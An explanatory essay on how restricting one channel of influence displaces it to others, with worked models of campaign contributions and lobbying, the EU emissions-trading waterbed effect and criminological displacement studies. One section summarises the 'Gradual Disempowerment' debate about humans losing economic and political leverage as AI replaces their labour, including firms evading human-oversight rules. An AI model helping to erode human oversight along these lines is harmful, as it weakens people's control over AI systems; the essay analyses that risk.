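# Rerouting of influence when one channel is blocked

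## How blocked influence can find another route

A law that limits one way of gaining political influence can lead people to use another. Suppose a property developer wants a zoning change and donates to the campaign of a legislator who could bring it about. When she reaches the legal limit on contributions, she uses the money she can no longer give to hire a lobbyist, who argues her case to officials. The campaign gets less of her money, but her influence over the legislator may have fallen a lot, a little or not at all, and nobody can tell which from the campaign's accounts.

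A channel is a route by which an actor turns resources into influence. Campaign contributions and lobbying are channels, and so is control over a phone's default settings, which most people never change. A restriction is a rule that closes a channel, caps it or makes it more expensive. Rerouting occurs when a restriction on one channel causes influence through other channels to grow. If a developer hires a lobbyist just after a contribution limit takes effect, but would have done so without the limit, that is not rerouting.

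The developer's fortune is a stock, or accumulated resource, and a donation is a flow, or a particular use of a stock to gain influence. A company's data and computing power are also stocks. If she has $20 million and the limit stops her from giving a further $50,000, she still has the $50,000 and can use it to seek influence another way. She might instead decide that lobbyists are a waste of money and spend it on something unrelated. How much of a blocked flow is rerouted depends on conditions that can differ a great deal from one restriction to the next.

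Several fields have their own name for something like this. In campaign finance, the hydraulic theory is that political money, like water, finds another path when a law blocks one. Economists who study regulated firms call it a waterbed effect when a regulator pushes down one of a firm's prices and another rises. If a regulator caps the fee that a mobile operator charges rival networks for connecting their calls, the operator may charge its own subscribers more. In finance, regulatory arbitrage means rearranging an activity so that it keeps its economic substance but falls under a lighter rule. For example, a company that isn't legally a bank might start making the loans that a bank used to make.

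These cases differ because the donor changes her method, the mobile operator changes a price, and the lending changes its legal form. Anyone checking for rerouting would have to look at the donor's other political spending in the first case, the rest of the operator's price list in the second, and the books of lenders outside the banking rules in the third.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry about artificial intelligence. It describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, as AI replaces them in each area, without any AI having to seize power.

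The argument starts with why large societal systems serve people as well as they do. People influence these systems explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies, states and cultures have needed human labour and participation to run at all. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep them alive and reasonably content, whether or not it holds elections.

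David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, mainly emphasised this implicit part in an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in January 2026. He pointed out that even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. He also thinks Canada's government ended its COVID lockdowns sooner than public health officials wanted because it needed people to keep the economy running. If machines replace the farmers, soldiers and workers, people may keep their votes, but governments will have much less reason to listen to them.

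People let it get that far mostly because the early steps are profitable. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* sketches a scenario in which a financial firm adopts an AI trading system that beats human traders. The firm makes money and its competitors copy it, so it doesn't experience the change as a loss of power. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy.

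Rerouting can happen when people resist being replaced. They might use the state or public attitudes to protect their place in the economy, for example with a law that reserves certain jobs for humans. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, predicts that companies that profit from replacing people would then have a reason to push both policy and public opinion towards replacement, and growing economic power to do it with. Success would make these companies richer still.

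### When the state makes up for lost wages

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that using one societal system to correct another can shift the burden instead of removing it. Their example is redistribution. Suppose AI takes over most paid work and people lose their wages, so the state taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This seems to solve the economic problem, because people can buy food and housing again.

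People who live on the state payment depend entirely on the government for their income, whereas a worker under a bad government still has a wage. The government also has less reason than before to care about them, because its revenue now comes from AI profits instead of citizens' labour.

This shifts people's exposure from the labour market to politics. Strictly speaking, it isn't rerouting of the developer's kind, since nobody has to move a resource from one channel to another, but it does encourage rerouting. Duvenaud expects that citizens who live on a state payment would become something like full-time activists, putting the effort that once went into work into politics, because persuading the government to favour their group would be the only way left to get richer. He thinks governments would find this intolerable and would take away people's means of protest.

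How bad the shift is depends on the state that takes on the burden. Duvenaud compares two countries with oil wealth. In Saudi Arabia, the princes' many relatives hold comfortable make-work jobs, and anyone who causes trouble for Mohammed bin Salman will probably lose theirs. Norway already had a strong democratic government, which managed to commit itself to sharing the money. So the argument about shifted burdens suggests that a country would want a robust democracy in place before most of its citizens came to live on the payment, but it doesn't show that redistribution fails.

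To reduce citizens' dependence on the state, Tom Davidson (2025) suggested in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money, require them by law to invest it, and let them draw only the interest. Citizens would then own a stock of capital instead of relying on a flow of payments that the state controls, so their income would not depend on a new political decision every year.

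In the discussion under Davidson's essay, Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied to the general argument from ownership that property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so the state still becomes "a more load-bearing component of the system". Davidson asked why the state would become more load-bearing when property already depends on it completely. Another participant, replying on Kulveit's behalf, said that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. That seems right. A capital grant would give the state fewer occasions to fail people, but a single failure, such as a confiscation, could leave them with nothing.

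### Whether the losses really feed on each other

All this assumes that losses of influence in the economy, in culture and in the state reinforce one another. Davidson found that unconvincing, because the three systems start out in reasonable shape and might just as well help keep each other that way. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the people who own the capital. People with money decide which culture sells, and they can defend their control of the state. Davidson thinks that very few people could end up holding power. But he guesses that all humans losing power after researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

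One of the paper's co-authors agreed that the economy and culture are tightly coupled but did not find this reassuring, because coupled systems can go wrong together. This co-author worried most that the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible would prevail, which could happen while humans still held most of the money. Kulveit added that consumers don't enter the market with fixed preferences, since culture largely forms them. As an example, he cited anonymous Twitter accounts run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, which in his view influence what Elon Musk thinks despite a ten-million-fold difference in wealth.

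Davidson conceded that ordinary economic competition could shift culture towards handing over control even if people stayed rich, and he said he didn't regard the feedback as guaranteed to protect human power. The two sides still disagreed about the direction of the coupling, and neither had measurements that could settle it.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen argued that AIs in China and AIs in America are unlikely to collude much, that rich people don't collude all that much either, and that "checks and balances forever" is therefore the likelier outcome. He observed that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies hardly ever unite like that. His argument has some force when applied to ownership, since many rival owners of AI will often get in each other's way. It has less force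 against the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't need collusion. Each firm can replace its staff for its own reasons, just as a thousand developers can each hire a lobbyist without ever meeting.

The most useful criticism for rerouting is probably in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He objects that feedback in these scenarios only ever makes matters worse, as if nobody would fight back. He cites many historical counterexamples, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters whose union demanded rules on AI in 2023. He concedes that the direct effect of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

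If Jedlička is right, rerouting is also open to people who lose influence as workers, who can look for it in unions, in parties or on the street. But some of those channels depend on the value of people's labour, which AI erodes. A strike is a weak threat once nobody needs the strikers' work. Duvenaud made a similar point about the truckers who drove to Canada's capital during the pandemic and honked for weeks, saying that in future no one will have a big truck. Votes don't depend on labour as directly. So the resistance Jedlička expects would matter most if it came early, while people could still strike, and if they used it to secure political rights that would outlast their jobs.

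### Limits on AI as stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues discuss ways to slow the process by restricting what AI does, such as mandatory human oversight and progressive taxes on revenue from AI. They argue that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, so they regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps.

Suppose a rule requires a human to approve every insurance claim. If an AI system working alone would save insurers $2 a claim, hardly any would bother to evade the rule. If the AI improves until the saving is $200, the reward for evading the same rule is a hundred times larger. An insurer could employ a clerk to approve every claim without reviewing it. It could also spend some of the expected savings on lobbying for repeal, and the restriction would then have led to new spending on political influence.

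Duvenaud expects elected politicians to run into the same problem. He said they will all promise to keep humans in the loop and then not do it, because by then human oversight will work so much worse than the alternative. For example, once machines are better at surgery, a hospital that puts a human surgeon in charge will look irresponsible.

People can have a strong incentive to evade a rule without having a way to do it. Most employees have a good reason to cheat on income tax, but many can't because their employer sends the money to the state before they see it. How long a limit on AI lasts will depend on how easy it is to evade in practice, as well as on how much value it sacrifices. The argument that a limit will be temporary because it sacrifices a lot of value is therefore weaker than it first looks.

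A stopgap may also be worth having. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, simulated a society that delegates more and more of its government to AI. People's capacity to govern themselves fell past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting AI decisions and a guaranteed minimum of attention for high-impact problems. These figures depend on equations that Sahoo chose, so they illustrate how much delay a stopgap could provide rather than forecast it. Davidson thinks extra time is valuable because people will understand a slow process much better once it is under way and could use AI to help them respond.

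Sahoo is less hopeful, and argues that using one system to regulate another fails because both are short-sighted in the same way. Sahoo proposes separating the systems by controlling the movement of capital between them and limiting corporate political speech, so that economic power can't buy political influence. But a limit on corporate speech restricts only one channel. The company would still have its money and a reason to spend it on lobbyists.

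## Estimating how much influence will move

Lawmakers considering a cap on a company's political spending would like to know how much of its influence will return through lobbyists. The displacement rate is the increase in other channels divided by the decrease in the restricted one. If a limit cuts campaign contributions by $100,000 and causes companies to spend $60,000 more on lobbyists, the displacement rate is 60% in money. The rate in influence could be much lower or higher, because $1,000 of lobbying may sway a legislator less or more than $1,000 for her campaign. Criminologists usually measure the displacement of crime by counting events, such as burglaries.

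### A cap that moves everything

A fixed cap on emissions makes the displacement rate 100% by construction. The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which covers power stations, factories and flights within Europe, originally worked this way. The EU issued a fixed number of permits, each allowing its holder to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, and firms traded them. Suppose a government closes a coal plant that would have emitted a million tonnes. The owner no longer needs permits for those emissions, so the price of permits falls until other firms, such as a cement works that had planned to cut its emissions, buy them and emit the million tonnes instead.

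Climate economists also use the term "waterbed effect", in their case for emissions that move elsewhere when a policy cuts them in one place. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, put the effect at 100% under a fixed cap on total emissions and at zero under a simple carbon tax, which doesn't fix the total.

The cap also has to be binding, meaning that firms will eventually want every permit. Sandbag (2016), a climate think tank, listed ways a saved permit might never be used. Governments might retire it, the EU might replace the trading system first, or emissions might fall permanently below the cap. A big surplus might also convince politicians that a tighter cap would be cheap. In Sandbag's *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), the total surplus at the start of 2026 was 1.7 times the emissions the system covered in 2025. But firms can keep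 permits for later years, so even a surplus that large doesn't prove that the cap will never bind.

In 2018 the EU adopted rules for cancelling surplus permits. When firms together hold more than 833 million unused permits, the EU withholds some permits from the next auctions and puts them in a reserve. Since 2023 it has cancelled whatever the reserve holds above a threshold. A saved permit adds to the surplus, so the EU withholds and eventually cancels part of a permit in response. Perino (2018) pointed out in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed* that the long-term cap would now depend on what happened in the market.

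How much of a saving lasts depends on when it is made. Under the 2018 rules, the EU was to withhold 12% of the surplus permits each year from the mid-2020s. If a power company saved 100 permits in 2025, the EU would withhold 12 of them in the first year, 12% of the remaining 88 in the second, and so on. If withholding stopped in 2030, other firms could use the remaining 53. Perino and colleagues estimated this share, called the waterbed effect, at 21% for permits saved in 2020, 53% for 2025 and 100% from 2030. They assumed that withholding would stop in 2030, when the surplus fell below 833 million permits, but other estimates of that date ranged from 2022 to the late 2030s.

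A cut that a government announces far ahead can even raise total emissions, according to simulations in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices* (Bruninx and Ovaere, 2022). If firms learn today that a coal plant will close after the EU has stopped withholding permits, they expect permits to be cheap later. The price therefore drops now, so firms emit more, the surplus of permits shrinks and the EU cancels fewer of them.

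Bruninx and Ovaere also found the reverse under rules the European Commission proposed in 2021. Under these rules, when the surplus is only moderately above 833 million permits, the EU would withhold the entire excess. One saved permit could then lead the EU to cancel up to 1.67 permits. The EU counts the surplus in December but spreads the withholding over twelve months from the following September, so by the next count it has withheld only a third of the saved permit. It then counts the other two-thirds again and withholds that as well.

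Those rules are now in force. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) put the surplus at 1,023 million permits, so the EU is withholding 190 million over the year from September 2026. The Commission had proposed that the EU stop cancelling permits. According to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026), member states and the European Parliament agreed in October to keep cancelling them, but only when the reserve holds more than 700 million permits, up from 400 million. Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

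On the Commission's figures, the reserve should hold roughly 650 million permits at the end of 2026. If the new threshold applies by then, the EU will cancel none of them, and they could return to the market in a later year. So a vote on the reserve can change how much good a coal closure does.

Savings can also leak before the permit market reacts. In July 2008 the Netherlands introduced a tax of €11.25 on short flights and €45 on long ones. In the year before the government abolished it, Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost nearly two million passengers because of the tax, but about one million more Dutch passengers flew from foreign airports, a displacement rate of about 50%. Perino and colleagues combine the two leaks by multiplying the shares of the saving that remain after each. With the 2020 waterbed effect of 21%, a tonne saved at Dutch airports would cut total emissions by 0.5 × 0.79,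 or about 0.4 tonnes.

Influence has no fixed total, unlike emissions permits under a cap, so the comparison with a cap can't make the hydraulic theory certain. A property developer may have a fixed political budget, but her money may buy less influence when she spends it elsewhere. A council will also hold only one vote on her zoning change. If she has less influence over that vote, someone else has more, perhaps the residents or a rival developer, but that doesn't give her back what she lost. Whether she regains her influence depends on her budget, her other channels and what she wants.

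### Two channels and one budget

Suppose the developer spends x1 thousand dollars on campaign contributions and x2 thousand on lobbying, and that her influence is

4√x1 + 3√x2.

The square roots give her diminishing returns. Her first $1,000 of contributions buys 4 units of influence, but she needs $4,000 to get 8. Influence has no natural unit, so the numbers are useful only for comparing her position before and after a restriction.

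She has $100,000 and gets the most influence by splitting it so that the last $1,000 spent on each channel adds the same amount. An extra $1,000 adds about 2/√x1 units through contributions and 1.5/√x2 through lobbying. Both equal 0.25 when she spends $64,000 on contributions (x1 = 64) and $36,000 on lobbying (x2 = 36). Contributions then give her 4 × 8 = 32 units and lobbying 3 × 6 = 18, for a total of 50.

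Now the state bans contributions and she puts the whole $100,000 into lobbying, which gives her 3 × 10 = 30 units. Her lobbying spending has risen by the $64,000 she used to contribute, so the displacement rate in money is 100%. But her influence through lobbying has risen by only 12 units, compared with the 32 she lost from contributions, so the displacement rate in influence is 37.5%. A journalist who looked only at spending would conclude that the ban had failed completely, although it had reduced her total influence by two-fifths.

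She keeps 60% of her influence, which is the square root of the share of her budget that already went to lobbying (36%). This shortcut works whatever numbers replace the 4 and the 3. If she had put 4% of her money into lobbying, she would keep 20% of her influence after the ban, and with 81%, she would keep 90%. So a forecaster who trusted the square-root assumption could estimate her remaining influence from her accounts, without knowing how effective either channel was.

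The square roots are a big assumption, however. If influence grows with spending to the power *a*, the fraction of her influence she keeps is her lobbying share raised to the power 1 − *a*. With *a* at 0.9, where returns hardly diminish, the same 64–36 split leaves her with about 90% of her influence instead of 60%. When returns are nearly constant, she would split her money this way only if the channels were almost equally good, so she loses little when one closes. A forecaster would need evidence about how quickly the returns to lobbying diminish as spending rises.

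If the state caps her contributions at $36,000 instead of banning them, she moves $28,000 to lobbying and gets 24 units of influence from each channel. Her total falls from 50 to 48. Contributions lose 8 units and lobbying gains 6, so the displacement rate in influence is 75%, twice the rate under the ban. The first dollars she moves lose hardly any of their effect, because before the cap the last dollar bought the same amount of influence in both channels. The failure of a mild cap therefore doesn't show that a strict one would fail too.

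All this assumes that she will spend $100,000 on politics whatever happens. Suppose instead that each unit of influence is worth $4,000 to her and that she spends only while the influence she gains is worth at least what she spends. She starts with the same split of $64,000 and $36,000, because another $1,000 in either channel would buy about 0.25 units, worth $1,000. After the ban, raising her lobbying from $36,000 to $37,000 would buy 0.248 units, worth about $993, so she leaves it at $36,000. Her influence drops to 18 units, and she uses the $64,000 for something else, such as land. The displacement rate is zero in both money and influence.

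Her accounts before the ban look the same in both versions, so a forecaster can't tell from a single year of them which one applies. If her political spending stayed at $100,000 when a much larger project came up, she probably works to a fixed budget. A trade association that collects dues for political work is likely to do the same, since it has few other uses for the money. A firm that could pay the money out to its shareholders has more reason to stop spending when the returns fall.

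### Substitutes and complements

Two channels are substitutes if losing one makes the other more worth using, and complements if losing one makes the other less effective. In the calculation so far, the channels are neither, since a dollar of lobbying buys as much influence after the ban as before. The developer with a fixed budget lobbies more only because she has spare money.

Lobbying and contributions become substitutes if she needs a definite amount of influence. Suppose she needs 50 units to win over the last member of the planning committee, and anything less is useless. Without contributions, she would have to spend about $278,000 on lobbying. If the zoning change is worth $300,000 to her, she will spend the money and recover all the influence she lost, but if it is worth only $250,000, she will spend nothing. This kind of fixed requirement is the closest that influence comes to a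 fixed emissions cap, but displacement is complete only if she can afford the lobbying and the outcome is worth the cost.

For complements, suppose that contributions get her lobbyist a meeting and the lobbyist then has to make the case. Her influence might be √(x1·x2). With $100,000, she would spend $50,000 on each and again have 50 units. After a ban on contributions, she would have no influence, however much she spent on lobbying, because her lobbyist would never get a meeting.

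| Restriction and spender | Lobbying afterwards | Influence afterwards (50 before) | Displacement rate in money | Displacement rate in influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban, fixed budget | $100,000 | 30 | 100% | 37.5% |
| $36,000 cap, fixed budget | $64,000 | 48 | 100% | 75% |
| Ban, spends only while it pays | $36,000 | 18 | 0% | 0% |
| Ban, needs 50 units and will pay for them | $278,000 | 50 | 378% | 100% |
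| Ban, influence needs both channels | Useless at any level | 0 | Depends on whether she keeps spending | 0% |

Organisations that give to campaigns often also lobby. In the United States they usually give through a political action committee (PAC), a fund set up to donate to candidates. Tripathi, Ansolabehere and Snyder used lobbying disclosures under a 1995 law and found that groups with both a lobbyist and a PAC accounted for 70% of interest-group spending and 86% of PAC contributions. *Conflating Lobbying and PACs* found that most politically active organisations only lobby and only a small percentage do both, but that the biggest lobbying spenders almost always have a PAC.

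A limit on contributions would therefore mostly affect groups that already have lobbyists. They could move the money into lobbying without first learning how lobbying works.

These figures don't show that the channels are complements. The developer used both from the start, under a formula that added them together, and anyone with a lot at stake will probably do more of everything. In *Systemic and Sequential Links between Campaign Donations and Lobbying*, Kim, Stuckatz and Wolters Freiheyt looked at the order of events in more than 75 million American records of lobbying and contributions since 1999. They compared the later lobbying of firms that had donated to a politician with that of similar firms that hadn't. They found that interest groups donate to legislators they expect to handle the bills they want to lobby on later. This is consistent with donations giving lobbyists access, but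 also with a firm that cares about one committee trying every channel.

Better evidence would come from a change in one channel that the firms didn't choose. *The Market for Political Influence*, a working paper, studies what happened when corporate campaign spending became legal. If the two channels were strong substitutes, firms should have lobbied less once they could spend on campaigns, with an elasticity of about −0.5. The paper's estimate was +0.09. This is only one working paper, and an estimate so close to zero looks more like the case of the developer who spends only while it pays than like strong complements. The paper also studies the opening of a channel, not the blocking of one. A firm can find new money for a new channel, whereas a ban leaves it with money it may already have set aside for politics.

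### When a ban reduces influence or harm

If the developer was already spending her money as well as she could, a ban on contributions can't increase her influence while her resources and the returns to each channel stay the same. She could have put everything into lobbying before the ban, but she chose a mixture because it gave her more influence. The ban reduces her influence a lot if lobbying is a poor substitute for contributions, if she spends less when the returns fall, or if lobbying depended on the contributions.

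Switching costs also reduce the influence she keeps. Suppose her budget is fixed and she spends $36,000 of the money she moves on finding new lobbyists and teaching them about her project. She then has $64,000 of useful lobbying and 24 units of influence, and the displacement rate in influence falls from 37.5% to about 19%. If she pays these costs only once, she will be back at 30 units the next year. An evaluation in the first year after a ban can therefore overstate the ban's lasting effect.

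Harm can rise even though influence falls. If the law makes her publish her contributions but not her meetings, journalists and opponents can respond to the contributions but will often miss the meetings. Suppose a unit of influence through lobbying does *h* times as much harm as a unit through contributions. With a fixed budget, total harm is 32 + 18*h* before the ban and 30*h* after it, so the ban increases harm if *h* is more than about 2.67.

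A restriction reduces harm as long as *h* times the displacement rate in influence is less than one. Under the $36,000 cap, that rate is 75%, so *h* must be below 1.33. A mild cap is therefore more likely than a ban to increase harm if lobbying is the more harmful channel. This limit doesn't apply to the developer who spends only while it is profitable, because her lobbying doesn't grow.

Perino and colleagues describe a similar reversal in electricity. They consider a hypothetical country that sets a minimum carbon price for its own power stations and replaces the lost output with imported power that is twice as carbon-intensive. For every tonne it saves at home, emissions abroad rise by 1.33 tonnes.

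A carbon price on one country's power stations leaves people looking for the same electricity elsewhere. German subsidies for wind and solar power had the opposite effect, because the cheap electricity reduced demand for coal and gas power, including power that Germany would otherwise have imported. Perino and colleagues estimate that for each tonne of emissions the subsidies cut inside Germany in 2020, total emissions fell by 1.19 tonnes, even after the waterbed effect. Criminologists would call the extra reduction a diffusion of benefits.

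A government can try to reduce the demand for influence in the same way. If a unit of influence is worth $2,000 to the developer instead of $4,000, and she spends only while the return exceeds the cost, she will cut her contributions to $16,000 and her lobbying to $9,000. Her influence halves to 25 units, and none of it moves to another channel. A council could do this by deciding zoning applications under published rules that leave officials little discretion. This would have less effect on a group with a fixed political budget, which would spend the money on another issue.

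### What the model leaves out

The developer in the model has no opponents. Suppose a residents' association opposes her and has $25,000, which it gives to campaigns because it has no access to lobbyists. Before the ban, the association has 4 × 5 = 20 units of influence and the developer has 50, a lead of 30. After the ban, it has none and she has 30, so her lead is the same. The ban changes nothing if the legislator responds to the difference between them, but it helps the developer if the legislator responds to their shares, because hers rises from about 70% to 100%. So a correct forecast of one actor's influence can still lead to a wrong prediction about the zoning decision.

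Legislators react too. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) argues that they decide whether to delegate a choice to an agency partly by anticipating how interest groups will respond. If a ban on contributions led the legislature to hand zoning to an agency, a lobbyist might be worth more or less there than before, in which case the 3 in the formula would no longer be right.

Some influence also does good. *Side-Effects of Campaign Finance Reform* models interest groups that give politicians both money and information relevant to policy. A lobbyist who tells a legislator that a planned road would flood may be helping her. If influence through lobbying does less harm than influence through contributions, *h* is below one, and some displacement into lobbying is an improvement.

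The model also leaves out timing. A developer who hears in June that the state will ban contributions in January can make next year's donations this year. A ban that took effect immediately would give her less time to prepare. Bruninx and Ovaere's coal closure example shows how much an early announcement can change the result, but the effect in their example works through the price of permits, and contributions have no such market.

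The model's most serious gap is that it includes only two channels, and people can invent others. The developer might fund a charity that the legislator likes, or hire the legislator's former chief of staff. If she finds something as effective as contributions, she is back at 50 units, and if she finds something better that she had never thought of, the ban leaves her with more influence than before. Her old accounts don't show channels she hasn't used yet, but a forecaster can look at what similar people did after similar bans elsewhere, and can treat the 30 units as an estimate for the first few years.

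## Measuring displacement: the evidence from crime prevention

Critics of targeted policing have long argued that it only moves crime elsewhere. If police heavily patrol one street, burglars will go to the next. Criminologists have tested this claim for decades, and they have better methods for measuring displacement than researchers in most other fields.

Criminologists distinguish displacement by place, time, target, method, offence and offender. Suppose police start patrolling a street where burglars break into houses at night. The burglars might move to the next street, come in the afternoon instead, burgle shops, talk their way in through the front door, or give up burglary and steal cars. If the police arrest them all, other burglars may take over the street.

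Some displacement is an improvement. If the burglars turn to shoplifting, most residents will be glad, but if they turn to armed robbery, the patrols may have done more harm than good. Criminologists call the first benign displacement and the second malign displacement. Patrols can also cause a diffusion of benefits, in which crime declines on streets that the police never targeted.

### Comparing three areas

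To measure displacement by place, researchers count crimes in three areas before and after the patrols begin. The treated area gets the patrols. The buffer, usually a ring of surrounding blocks, is where displaced crime would most likely go. The control area resembles the treated area but is too far away for the patrols to affect it, so researchers use it to estimate what would have happened without them.

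The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* recommends choosing a buffer that offenders have some reason to move to, that is neither too large nor too small, and that no other police operation affects. If police clear a park, the right buffer may be another park several blocks away. The buffer can also be another way of committing the same crime. When a city puts gates on the alleys behind houses, researchers can use burglaries through the front as the buffer. Similarly, someone studying a ban on campaign contributions could use lobbying as the buffer and a similar state without a ban as the control.

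Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, combined the counts into one number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). R, D and C stand for the number of crimes in the treated area, the buffer and the control area, with *b* for before and *a* for after. The formula, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, is

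WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb).

Here is an example with invented counts.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected without patrols |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treated | 200 | 120 | 180 |
| Buffer | 100 | 108 | 90 |
| Control | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |

The top of the fraction is 108/900 − 100/1,000 = 0.02, and the bottom is 120/900 − 200/1,000 = −0.067. The quotient is therefore −0.3.

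The last column of the table shows how this number arises. Crime fell by 10% in the control area, so without patrols the researchers would have expected 180 crimes in the treated area and 90 in the buffer. The patrols prevented 60 crimes in the treated area and led to 18 extra in the buffer, a net reduction of 42. Since 18 is 30% of 60, the quotient is the displacement rate, counted in crimes, with a minus sign in front.

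A positive quotient means diffusion of benefits, and anything below −1 means that displacement outweighed the gain. This interpretation is valid only if the patrols reduced crime in the treated area, because the quotient would also be positive if crime rose in both the treated area and the buffer, relative to the control area.

Leaving out the control area can be very misleading. Crimes fell by 80 in the treated area and rose by 8 in the buffer, and these raw counts suggest a displacement rate of only 10%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Consider geographical and temporal displacement* illustrates a worse mistake, which is to use the buffer as the control. The displaced crimes would then make the patrols look more successful. Because crime in the buffer rose by 8%, a researcher who made this mistake would have expected 216 crimes in the treated area and would credit the patrols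 with preventing 96.

Chance also matters more for the buffer than for the treated area. If crimes happen independently of one another, chance would typically shift the estimate of 60 prevented crimes by about 19 in either direction, and the estimate of 18 displaced crimes by about 14. The researchers could be fairly sure that the patrols worked, but the true displacement could be anything from slightly below zero to most of the gain.

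### What most studies find

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks or lighting. They found displacement in 26% of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it usually cancelled only part of the gain.

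Most evaluators had set out to test whether a measure worked and had looked for displacement afterwards. In *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010) describe a project in Jersey City, New Jersey, that they designed to detect displacement. They chose one small area known for street prostitution and another known for drug dealing and violence. They looked for crimes that people commit for money, because those offenders would feel the most pressure to continue. They also made sure that crime in the surrounding blocks was low enough for them to detect an increase and high enough to detect a decrease.

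Police then concentrated on the two areas. In the drug area, a team of nine narcotics officers worked where two officers had worked before. Two rings of blocks around each area got no extra policing, and officers who made an arrest there had to justify it. Trained observers watched the streets more than 6,000 times, for 20 minutes each time.

In the first month, prostitution in the target area fell from about three incidents per observation to one. After the researchers adjusted for citywide trends, it had also fallen in both surrounding rings, by 38% to 64% depending on the ring and the period. Observed drug activity fell by 55% in its target area in the first month. It fell in the surrounding rings as well, but there had been so little there that the drop wasn't statistically significant. The study had no comparison sites, so these results depend on the citywide adjustment, which used calls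 to the police. Even so, falls this large in the rings are hard to explain if crime had simply moved nearby.

Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 suitable studies of policing in targeted areas and combined the results of the 16 that had enough data for a meta-analysis. On average, crime fell by a statistically significant amount in the targeted areas. Any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and crime there was more likely to fall than to rise, an effect called diffusion of benefits.

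Studies that look for displacement only within a block or two would miss a dealer who moved across town. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) therefore reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered larger areas, such as whole neighbourhoods or cities. It combined the results of 20 and found no significant displacement or diffusion. But none of the 43 was a randomised experiment, so other differences between the areas may have influenced the results.

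Newer reviews have mostly similar findings. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews of crime prevention in particular places and concluded that these measures don't substantially displace crime to nearby areas. But many of the reviews draw on the same studies, so together they provide much less evidence than 17 independent reviews would.

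Braga, Schnell and Welsh (2024), in *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, looked at programmes that tackle problems such as public drinking and abandoned buildings. Of 30 tests for displacement and diffusion of benefits, 14 found only diffusion, 10 found neither, three found both and three found only displacement. Crime was about 19% lower near treated places than near comparison places, which is a large diffusion of benefits. They report this as 24% lower, but their ratio means that crime was 24% higher near the comparison places.

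A review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, found signs of displacement in 38 of 69 studies published up to March 2021. That share, about 55%, is more than twice the 26% that Guerette and Bowers reported, but CREST counted a study if it found any form of displacement, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted individual tests. CREST also found diffusion in 30 of the 33 studies that had measured it. That proportion is probably too high, because researchers may be more likely to report on diffusion when they have seen some.

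### Small increases on thousands of streets

Most of the experiments behind these reviews were small. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) report in *Place-based interventions at scale* that the median study of hot spots policing (extra policing where crime is most concentrated) had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Some studies measured displacement only within a block or two, or only after the extra policing had ended.

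Blattman and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá on a much larger experiment. In 2016 they randomly chose 756 of 1,919 streets with crime problems, and the police raised patrol time there from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months. Some streets got better lighting and cleaning, either in addition to the extra patrols or instead of them. The city hired no new officers, but each patrol covered about 130 streets and gave extra time to only two, so the other streets lost little patrol time.

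The researchers couldn't treat every unpatrolled street as a control, because crime might have moved there. They grouped these streets by distance from the nearest treated street: up to 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and more than 500 metres. A rise in crime on the nearest streets relative to the most distant ones suggested displacement. The method still assumes that crime didn't move far. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), which uses the Bogotá data to develop a statistical test, points out that every street in the city may have been affected to some degree.

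In the 2019 version of their paper, Blattman and colleagues estimated that the treated streets had about 100 fewer reported crimes over the eight months, but the city as a whole had about 800 more, a 2% increase. That implies about 900 extra crimes elsewhere. Nearly 78,000 streets outside the experiment lay within 250 metres of a street in it, so this is roughly one crime for every 87 streets. No resident or police commander would notice such a change, and a study of 30 hot spots would have almost no chance of detecting it.

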